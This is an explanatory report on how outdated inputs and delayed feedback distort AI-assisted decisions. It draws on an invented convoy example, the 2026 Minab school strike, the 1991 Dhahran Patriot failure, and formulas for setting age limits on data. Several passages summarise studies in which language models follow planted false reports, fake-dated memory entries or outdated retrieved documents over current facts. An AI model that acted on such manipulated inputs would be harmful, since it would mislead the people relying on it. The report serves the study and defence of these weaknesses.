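# Outdated inputs and delayed feedback in AI-assisted decisions

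## What an AI recommendation is built on

A decision support system is software that turns data into an assessment or a recommendation for a person who decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives navigation apps that propose a route as an example. Medicine, logistics and the military also use such systems. Military systems support decisions that take anywhere from months, as in planning an operation, to seconds, as in air defence.

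*What is AI?* gives the definition of an AI system that member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in 2023. Under this definition, an AI system infers from the input it receives how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The definition does not require the input to be accurate or recent. Software can calculate correctly from information that went out of date an hour ago, and the person who reads the recommendation may have no way to tell.

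### A convoy and a bridge

This example and its numbers are invented. A medical convoy in a conflict zone can take two routes. The short one crosses a bridge and takes 20 minutes. The long one takes 45 minutes and is always open. The bridge is near the end of the short route, so a crew that finds it destroyed has to drive back and take the long route, for a total of 85 minutes (20 out, 20 back and 45 on the long route).

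Fighting destroys standing bridges in the area at a rate of 0.1 an hour, so each one has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being destroyed in any given minute. Nobody repairs destroyed bridges. The convoy's planning system recommends the short route because its last report on the bridge reads "open". The age of that report is measured up to the convoy's arrival at the bridge, not just until the leader looks at the screen, because arrival is when the crew needs the bridge.

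### From the bridge to the screen and back

The ICRC report lists five decisions behind a military action: understanding the environment, setting an objective, planning, executing, and evaluating the effects. Many of the problems with inputs arise while people are still trying to understand the environment, before they have a plan.

An AI recommendation begins with an event: a shell hits the bridge, or none does. The *observation time* is when a drone camera or a person on the bank sees the result. Later times include when a clerk recorded the report, when the system received it, and when the screen displayed it. A poorly designed interface may show any of these beside the word "open". The report travels by radio or data link to a database. Its *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it on the way.

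A system's *data access* is the set of sources it can read when it produces a recommendation. The system uses these sources to update its *world model*, an internal estimate of the current situation and how it will change. For the convoy, the world model may be just a table of roads and their statuses, or it may give the probability that each bridge is still usable, which falls as the last sighting gets older.

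The system then ranks the options by an *assumed objective*, the goal and constraints that determine which option comes first. In the convoy's case this appears to be travel time, but the leader should not assume so. According to the OECD page, a developer may write an objective directly into a system, or it may be implicit in rules or training data, and when it is implicit in training data, even the engineers may not know what it is.

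The leader decides whether to accept the recommendation, reject it, or send someone to look at the bridge first. Looking again is worth doing if the *value of information*, which is how much a second look is expected to improve the result, is high enough. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that AI moves commanders and staffs from assembling a picture of the situation to interpreting it, since machines now do much of the sorting and correlating. The ICRC report adds that one system may combine several analyses into a single output, which leaves the human to approve or refuse a finished plan. An officer who receives a finished map may not see the date and source of each report, which officers handled when they pinned the reports to the map themselves.

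Finally, the action takes effect, here when the convoy reaches the river. The time from observation to that moment is the input's *age at use*. A *stale input* is one old enough at use that refreshing it might change the decision. Staleness therefore depends on the decision as well as the input's age. A week-old report on the long route is not stale, because that route is always open. News of the trip arrives later, after a *feedback delay*, and only then can anyone correct the picture or learn from the choice.

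### Four breaks, one recommendation

Suppose the drone that watches the bridge crashes at noon. This is *sensor loss*, which means that a source of observations has failed, is blocked, or never covered the thing in question. The database still lists the bridge as "open" from the drone's last pass, a *carried-forward value*, and users can't tell from the map whether nothing has changed or no readings have arrived. A better design would switch visibly into a *degraded mode*, in which the system works with reduced function because it has lost sensors or links. Uneven coverage can distort the picture even when every sensor works. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes platforms that flood the data stream with one sensor's readings from one area, so that people and computers give that source too much weight.

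*Deception* is deliberate action by someone else to make the inputs show what is false. For example, the bridge may be down, but an armed group that wants the convoy at the river reports it as "open" in the usual format of a local observer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are poor at resisting deception. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested two models on questions they could answer correctly on their own, but gave them a wrong text with each question. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 12.0%. Adding separate notes on what the model already knew raised these figures to 67.0% and 32.2%. Such notes would do little for the convoy, because no model can know from its training whether a particular bridge is standing this afternoon. The false message can only be checked against another observation.

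In a third version, a scout watches the bridge fall and reports it at once, but the radio link is dead and the report never arrives. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) reproduced something close to this with small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), which had to complete tasks such as booking a user's usual airline. When the stored fact was out of date and the models had no current information to contradict it, they acted on it in 92 to 100% of cases.

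Their other test is more worrying. The models also saw the correct current value, and the largest one ignored a plain outdated note every time. When the researchers made the note look recent, the same model followed it every time. A date just one day later than the genuine entry's was enough to cause the switch. The larger models could read the dates correctly, and the false date did the most damage to the models that were best at using dates.

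Delay is the least dramatic of the four. Every link works, but a headquarters collects the reports and forwards them only every three hours, so the "open" report is authentic and complete but late. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests a simple version of the convoy's problem. A model had to cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice without stepping into a hole, using a stored note for each of the 64 squares that marked it safe or dangerous. Sun and Zhang then changed some squares, which made about 14% of the notes false, and also showed the model the complete current grid. GPT-4o stepped into a hole in 28.0% of runs when it had only the current grid, and in 74.4% when it also had the old notes. Removing notes that conflicted with the grid brought the rate down to 31.6%. GPT-4o is an old model and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones, but it did have current information,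 which the convoy leader lacks.

### Why the confidence does not fall

The convoy leader's screen shows a short route and an open bridge in all four cases. When the system ranks the routes, the entry for the bridge is the same in each case, and according to the ICRC report, a rule-based system always produces the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems may vary somewhat from one run to the next, but that variation does not depend on whether a drone has crashed. The output can reflect the differences between the cases only if the input does, for example through an observation time, a warning that the drone has stopped transmitting, or a mark against an unverified source. If the designers left these out, later calculations cannot recover them.

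At best, a figure such as "95% confident" measures how firmly the conclusion follows from the data in the system, so it does not correct for outdated data.

A language model's confidence figure can be accurate on average but misleading in particular situations, a weakness that *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) describes mathematically. Researchers usually ask whether a model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A hypothetical diagnostic model is right in 90% of cases when it has the blood results and in 50% when it does not, and the two situations are equally common. If it reports 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is 20 points too low with the blood results and 20 points too high without them, and the doctor cannot tell from the figure which situation applies.

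Write *p* for the model's true chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has, and *c* for its confidence. Li and colleagues prove that the average of (*c* − *p*)² splits into two parts:

average of (*c* − *p*)² = error in each problem's average confidence + error in how confidence moves as the evidence changes

For the made-up model the first part is zero and the second is 0.2² = 0.04. An ordinary calibration test would miss it.

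The same researchers show that training can shrink this error. They gave models the same problem with different selections of the evidence, measured how often the answers were right, and trained the models' confidence to match. On real emergency admissions, Kimi K2.6's Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.219 to 0.105. These tests used only genuine evidence and varied how much of it the model saw, and which parts. The method is therefore relevant to missing sensors and broken links, but there is no reason yet to expect it to catch a planted message or an old report that looks complete.

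Untrained models show some reaction to missing evidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when none of the supplied texts supported the answer, calibration got worse, but confidence also became more diffuse. Users may not be able to interpret this signal, however. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty, and that people may overtrust a precise number even when calibration is good on average.

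Adding time stamps to the input helps only modestly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human judgements of whether an assistant should look information up again or answer from what it already had. The conversations had varying time gaps before the last question. Without time stamps, the models agreed with the human judgements about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% on the measure used. With time stamps, none got above 65%. Some looked things up again needlessly, and others relied on old answers.

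Wording on the screen can help show what a recommendation is based on. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. The convoy's equivalent would be to replace "bridge open" with "drone saw bridge open at 11:40, no contact since noon". The second message makes no prediction and is far more useful to the leader.

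### Old observations, old training data and bad reasoning

People use the phrase "outdated AI" for faults that need quite different repairs. If the convoy finds the bridge gone, for example, somebody will blame outdated AI, whichever fault was responsible.

The most likely fault in this example is an outdated observation. The drone's report on the bridge was true when it was made but false by the time the convoy arrived. Checking the bridge again would fix this, but retraining the system would not help.

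Training data can also be out of date. The OECD page distinguishes the input that developers use to build a system from the input it receives in operation, and the two age separately. A model that finished training a year ago can work from a report one minute old, while a system that learned driving times in peacetime may misjudge a road full of checkpoints even if its reports are fresh. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, the change can be deliberate. The ICRC, in its own observations on Holland Michel's report, warns that adversaries behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. The remedy is to retrain the system, or to stop using it where conditions no longer resemble those it learned from.

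A system can also reason badly from good data. For example, it may still put the bridge first when a recent and accurate report lists it as destroyed. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate this kind of error from missing information by sorting questions according to whether the supplied text held enough to answer them. Leading models of the time made mistakes even when the text was sufficient, and answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when it was not. Whether an answer is correct therefore does not prove whether the input was good. The paper's definition also counts a text as sufficient when the answer in it is false, so the outdated report on the bridge would pass this check for completeness despite being untrue.

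The faults can occur together. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information undermines something an assistant has stored. It found that assistants could recognise that a memory was outdated and still fail to apply the updated belief. This failure combines an old observation with a reasoning error, so a newer report alone might not correct it.

Rerunning the case with a verified, current report is a rough way to tell whether a bad recommendation came from an old observation, outdated training data or faulty reasoning. If the new recommendation is right, the old observation was at fault. If it is still wrong, the next step is to try a similar case from the period the training data covers. A correct recommendation there suggests that the training data was the problem, while a wrong one suggests that the reasoning was. A bad outcome can also occur when none of these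 was at fault. A bridge can fall five minutes after an honest report that it was standing, and as Pfaff points out, a plan that failed may still have been the best one available.

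## A case in full: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American database still listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. The entry had been correct about ten years earlier. Like the "open" report on the convoy's bridge, it had become outdated, but here several people had years to correct it.

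The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Satellite images examined by news organisations and human rights groups show the change at the site. Officials have said little on the record, and nearly everything about the databases, the warnings and the software comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of them about the inquiry's findings. Reports that agree may therefore rely on the same few sources.

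### The base becomes a school, 2013 to 2018

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, summarising CNN's reporting. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), also dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post reviewed the images and found that the walls were up by 2015 and a playground was visible by 2017, according to Newser.

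Reuters found other signs on the open internet: a school website with photographs of the pupils, and an entry for the school in a local business listing. The school's coloured walls were visible in satellite images as early as 2018. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes these findings in its file on the strike.

### An analyst's remark and two databases, 2019

In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached a commander. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026 (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, only one of whom gave the year. The New York Times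 had already reported that an analyst, presumably the same one, told one other person that the building looked like a school.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, is responsible for both the MIDB and its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The changeover is years late. Both systems are now in use, but the MIDB remains the authority for targeting under a non-public Pentagon doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, described the MIDB as "unable to meet current needs".

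According to the same doctrine, the MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. A building that the MIDB classed as a naval facility was presumably missing from those lists. An officer who checked the target against them would then have found no conflict, because the same mistake affected both the target's classification and the lists.

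### Later reviews and the order of updating, 2019 to 2026

Analysts reviewed the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the targeting database, according to sources cited in a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier.

If that figure is right, the imagery dates from about 2019. The wall, the separate entrance and the playground had appeared by then, so the imagery should have shown a walled-off site with a playground, and the classification must have been older than the imagery. CNN's sources, as Aydogan (2026) relays for the Anadolu Agency, said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the base beside the school. An officer who looked only at the date of the latest image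 would have thought the input was seven years old, but its relevant age was the time since anyone had last confirmed what the building was for.

Analysts tried to update the Iranian records before the war but did not finish. CNN's sources said the analysts started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, gives another reason: Iran's navy had historically ranked below Iran's missiles, China and North Korea among the DIA's priorities.

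This order is reasonable if the main worry is where a target is, since missile launchers, unlike buildings, can move. But a building can become a school, and a list sorted by mobility and threat will put that kind of change near the bottom.

The analysts also had a lot to update. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence began updating several thousand outdated targets there. Bloomberg's sources said that updating the critical information alone took more than a year.

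### The alerts and target vetting, early 2026

CNN reported on 7 July that alerts in the software for developing targets had flagged records whose intelligence needed fresh verification, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. The report, which the television station KEYT carried on its website, cites three unnamed people familiar with the decisions. Two of them said the commanders had acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. No named official has confirmed their account, and Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for operations against Iran, referred CNN's questions to the inquiry.

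Once a command has assembled its target list, the joint-force commander can also order *target vetting*, in which officials test the intelligence behind the list. They review any new imagery and any disagreement over what a target is. The analyst's remark would have mattered in that review. The doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable."

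Bloomberg also reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of records that still needed to be vetted again. Perhaps the vetting covered only part of the list, or the officials relied on the same database and images they were supposed to be checking.

Two other safeguards should have applied. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, according to a New York Times report in the Oman Observer. Central Command also had a team to reduce harm to civilians, but CNN reports that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk it from ten people to one.

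### The strike and the dead, 28 February 2026

Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the schoolyard with her preschool class when the first missile hit at around 11:16 a.m. She said the second came less than a minute later. The school had just closed because of the war, and staff were calling parents to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff took a group of pupils into the prayer room, and that the second missile hit that area. Airwars collected these accounts. Iran's education ministry, however, counted three strikes, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts the attack between 10:00 and 10:45.

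Airwars produced the best-documented count of the dead. Its researchers identified at least 157 people by name and put the total at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168. His total includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child.

The press often reported higher figures. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities who told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, 182 in all. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, about 120 of them children, but by October its figure was more than 150. The lower totals are probably more accurate, since the prosecutor's came after forensic work that included DNA tests, and Airwars checked names against independent sources.

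The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon that Iran does not have. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door while smoke was already rising near the school. On 11 March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

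Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, came closest to confirming this in public. He told a congressional committee on 19 May that the strike on the school "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility and described the school as "an active IRGC base". President Trump has denied that the United States was to blame.

### The dispute over Maven

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the American data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks targets by importance within Maven. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets. The Washington Post reports, and Military Times repeats, that Maven generated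 hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack on the school, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. It repeated this in October in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a summary of the reported findings, says more specifically that Central Command's staff apparently expected Maven to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence.

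Former military officials instead blamed humans, telling the news site Semafor in March that people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. According to Outlook India, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that went into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

These positions can all be true, despite appearing to conflict. The record was wrong because people had not corrected it. If the reported finding is right, other people then trusted the software to catch such errors, while the company that makes the software says that catching them was never its job. Together, these would mean that officers believed a check was taking place when nobody was carrying it out.

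The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) also puts the responsibility on the military in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She groups Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on a misidentified group in 2021 that killed ten civilians. American forces had already made grave errors of identification before this war.

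The strongest argument against the software, made by Defense One (2026), is that Maven lets the targeting process run faster than people can validate its steps. Cooper himself has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. But assembling a target list faster doesn't make it any faster to find out whether a building is now a school. If a command uses the saved time to process more targets, each one gets less human attention, even when the software makes no mistake.

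### Open questions

It is still unclear whether software nominated the school as a target. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon about this on 12 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, but their statements describe the campaign as a whole. Officers may have loaded an existing target list that included the building into Maven, or Maven may have proposed the building from its MIDB entry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself.

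Sources disagree about how the building was labeled. Bloomberg's sources said the records showed a naval facility. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, possibly because it was confused with a nearby arms depot. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. It is also unclear what the officers who approved the target saw on their screens, and whether that included a date.

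Investigators with access to the system could settle part of this with the test described earlier, by rerunning the software with the entry corrected.

### The unpublished inquiry and the changes since

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead the full investigation. The general submitted the findings in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and in June they were still under review at Central Command. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the release of the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

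In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to a committee within 30 days of completion. That rule would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

The report was still unpublished in early December, after the elections. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, wrote after the vote that the Pentagon still said it was investigating. The Army has got further with its inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. That report is not public either, but officers briefed the families in November, and reporters obtained a copy of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian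 drone strike*.

Some procedures have reportedly changed. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts it had cut from its civilian-harm team, and in October it held a symposium on reducing harm to civilians. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. Under an updated section, commands are to issue guidance on limiting civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. Palantir has built additional tools that recheck intelligence for gaps and inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project similar to an automatic comparison of target records with public sites such as Google Maps.

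The comparison with public maps is the most promising of these changes because the maps do not depend on the MIDB. But new flags will achieve little if commanders can set them aside as easily as they reportedly did the old alerts. The people who described the lack of a link between analysts' tools and the MIDB to Bloomberg said it was still causing problems in June.

### The check that was missing at each stage

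The table gives one check for each stage. It assumes that the anonymous accounts are right.

| Stage | What went wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The building becomes a school, by 2017 | The MIDB entry stayed the same | Compare the entry with a current image or public map |
| The analyst's remark, 2019 | It stayed in a tool with no link to the MIDB | Have the analyst confirm that someone has changed the MIDB entry |
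| Later reviews | Reviewers left the old classification in place | Ask when someone last confirmed the building's use, whatever the date of the image |
| Updating before the war | Fixed sites came last | Put fixed targets close to civilian buildings near the front of the queue |
| Approval of the target list | Commanders set the alerts aside | Hold back any target with an open alert until someone has verified it again |
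| Target vetting | Either it did not cover the school or it missed the change | Have someone identify the building from a recent image without seeing its label |

The first check needed no secret intelligence, since satellite images from the months before the attack showed playground markings. It would also have been fairly quick. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent image and a public map, checking 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces hit on the first day, would take about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working one eight-hour day. Unclear cases would take longer, but an analyst can take a doubtful building off the list before anyone has worked out what it is.

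## How to check the age of each input

To work out an input's age at use, the leader needs its observation time. This is often hard to find because several later times are added to a report before it appears on the screen.

### Four times on one report

A drone's camera shows the convoy's bridge standing at 11:40. A clerk records the sighting in a database at 12:05. Headquarters forwards its reports every three hours, and the convoy's system receives this one at 15:00. When the leader opens the map at 15:25, the software redraws it and displays "bridge open, last updated 15:25".

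If the convoy leaves at 15:30, it reaches the bridge at 15:50. The report is then 4 hours and 10 minutes old, but the time on the screen makes it look 25 minutes old. Every time in the chain is correct, but the one on the screen is for the map rather than the sighting.

Software can log the times of receipt and display automatically, but it can show an observation time only if a sensor or a person supplied one and every later system passed it on. Recording times can also mislead, because copying records into a new database may give ten-year-old entries the date of the copy.

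The leader should therefore ask which of the four times a timestamp records. Even the time of a later step sets a minimum age. A report that arrived six hours ago is at least six hours old, which may be enough to reject it, but one that arrived a minute ago could be any age. When a recommendation depends on many inputs, the leader needs the observation time of each one that could change the decision, since a map with 200 freshly checked roads looks up to date even if its information about one bridge is old.

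### One hour on a building, a ship and a patient

A building seen an hour ago is still in the same place and almost certainly has the same use. A ship sailing at 20 knots could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles (37 km) of where it was seen an hour ago, an area of more than 1,250 square nautical miles. After three hours, the area is nine times as large. The blood pressure of a patient who is bleeding internally can collapse within minutes, so a normal reading from an hour ago is almost useless to a surgeon.

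The same hour-old reading is fine for a stable patient whose doctor is reviewing long-term medication. Different facts about the same object can also change at different rates. A building's use can change, but its location hardly ever does, so the school's location could still be identified correctly from the seven-year-old imagery in the Minab case.

### Turning a rate of change into an age limit

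Standing bridges in the convoy's area fall at a rate of 0.1 an hour, so if one was standing *t* hours ago, the probability *p* that it still stands is

*p* = exp(−0.1*t*)

The expected time by the short route is then 20*p* + 85(1 − *p*) minutes, which simplifies to 85 − 65*p*, compared with 45 minutes by the long route.

| Age of the report on arrival at the bridge | Chance that the bridge stands | Expected time by the short route |
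|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 26 minutes |
| 3 hours | 0.74 | 37 minutes |
| 4.9 hours | 0.615 | 45 minutes |
| 6 hours | 0.55 | 49 minutes |

The short route has the lower expected time only while *p* is above 0.615, which is until the report is about 4.9 hours old. For the 11:40 sighting, the convoy must reach the bridge by about 16:31 and so leave by 16:11. A 15:30 departure is within the limit, but the expected time is 42 minutes, which saves less than three minutes. A leader who relied on the 15:25 stamp would expect a 23-minute trip.

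The same method works for other inputs. Estimate how fast the thing changes, find the probability at which the two options are equally good, and convert that probability into an age:

break-even probability = (cost if the input is wrong − cost of the alternative) ÷ (cost if it is wrong − cost if it is right)

age limit = ln(1 ÷ break-even probability) ÷ rate of change

For the convoy, the break-even probability is (85 − 45) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.615. The calculation can also include harms other than lost time. If a crew stranded at a broken bridge would come under fire, the leader might count that outcome as equivalent to a 300-minute trip. The break-even probability then rises to 0.91 and the age limit falls to 56 minutes, although the bridge is no more likely to fall.

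Doubling the rate of change halves the limit. The convoy can use a report for 2.4 hours at a rate of 0.2 an hour, and for 9.7 hours at a rate of 0.05. The exponential formula assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't suit changes that follow a timetable. If guards close a crossing at 18:00 every evening, the report expires at 18:00, whatever its age.

Software can make a similar estimate instead of carrying the last reading forward. In *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026) trained small models to predict the motion of three simulated robots whose sensors refreshed at different rates. Over 50 steps without new readings, models that received only the latest value from each sensor had 77 to 85% less squared error on the slowest sensors than a rule that kept the last reading. Adding each reading's age improved the predictions in only five of nine settings,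 so a system given an age field will not necessarily make good use of it. Perhaps the age was redundant, since a model can often infer from the history when a value last changed.

In the experiment, knowing when the next reading was due made no measurable difference to predictions when a refresh only reported the robot's state. Likewise, a drone pass scheduled for 18:00 does not make the bridge more likely to be standing at 15:50, although it may be a reason to wait.

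### When the rate is unknown or jumps

The simplest estimate of the rate is the number of bridges lost divided by the total hours that people watched them. Four losses in 40 bridge-hours give a rate of 0.1 an hour. The rate may be above zero even if no bridges were lost. If people watched five bridges for six hours each, a true rate of 0.1 would produce no losses about 5% of the time, so 0.1 is a cautious upper estimate. In general, the upper estimate after no losses is three divided by the bridge-hours of observation. Ten bridge-hours without a loss give an upper estimate of 0.3, which would cut the age limit to 1.6 hours.

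If there is no count, the leader can ask how high the rate would have to be to change the decision. For a report that will be one hour old at the bridge, the threshold is 0.49 an hour, which means that 38% of the standing bridges would fall every hour. If nobody thinks the rate is that high, its exact value doesn't matter. For a six-hour-old report, the threshold is only 0.08 an hour, and the leader should take the long route or have the bridge checked again unless there is good evidence that the rate is lower.

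A sudden change in the rate is more dangerous, because a limit that someone worked out carefully in quiet conditions may stay in the software. Suppose bridges fell at 0.01 an hour before an offensive. The age limit was then almost 49 hours. A report is 10 hours old when the offensive begins, and the rate jumps to 0.2. The hours before and after the jump count at different rates:

*p* = exp(−(0.01 × 10 + 0.2 × hours since the offensive began))

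The probability reaches 0.615 after another 1.9 hours, but the old limit would have kept the report in use for more than 38 hours. The start of a war, a storm or the loss of the first bridge in an area should therefore prompt a new calculation for every input, including those that seemed recent enough an hour earlier.

### When the clock is wrong: Dhahran, 1991

An input's age is the difference between two times, so an error in either time affects the age. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

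When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed radar returns only from an area around that point, called the *range gate*. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make the prediction, the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, which its 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. The error was less than a ten-millionth of a second per count, but it grew for as long as the system stayed on.

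After 8 hours, the calculated time was off by 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 55 metres. After 100 hours, roughly how long the Dhahran battery had been running, the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift was 687 metres, so the computer searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

The Army had the data to set a limit on running time two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50%, at which point the Patriot could not track a Scud. According to GAO, officials did not calculate this from the recordings because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The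 corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The faster a situation changes, the less clock error a decision can tolerate. A third of a second makes no difference to the convoy, but a time-zone mistake does. If the drone logs 11:40 in local time, three hours ahead of Greenwich, and the software reads this as Greenwich time, the map will show 14:40. At 15:50 the report will look 70 minutes old, and the bridge will seem to have an 89% chance of standing when the true figure is 66%. A quick check is to ask the source what time its clock shows now. A report dated in the future is also a clear warning of a clock error.

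### Outdated documents in retrieval

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers use it partly to make up for old training data. But the collection usually contains old documents too, and the text of a withdrawn guideline doesn't show that it was withdrawn.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions from medicine, law, software and platform policy to which the official answer had reversed. For each question a model answered correctly on its own, they gave it one outdated document based on an official source. When the document had only a plain heading that included the year, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their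 prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Using a stronger model does not prevent this. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right when given one outdated document per question.

The models followed current documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use retrieved text, but they were poor at judging whether it still applied. A test of this judgment used 50 reversals. It kept the old document and the question the same and changed the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document was still valid on one date but not on the other. Dates alone had little effect. When the input also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched answers correctly in all 50 pairs. The largest Llama model did so in 47 pairs when the cut-off was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller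 models improved less.

This suggests that a system should calculate the age limit itself and give the model the result. "Bridge open, seen 11:40, do not use after 16:31" leaves the model much less to work out than "bridge open, seen 11:40". The experiment used documents with known end dates, and nobody has tested this with a limit based on an estimated rate. Still, the limit is easy to add and would also help human readers.

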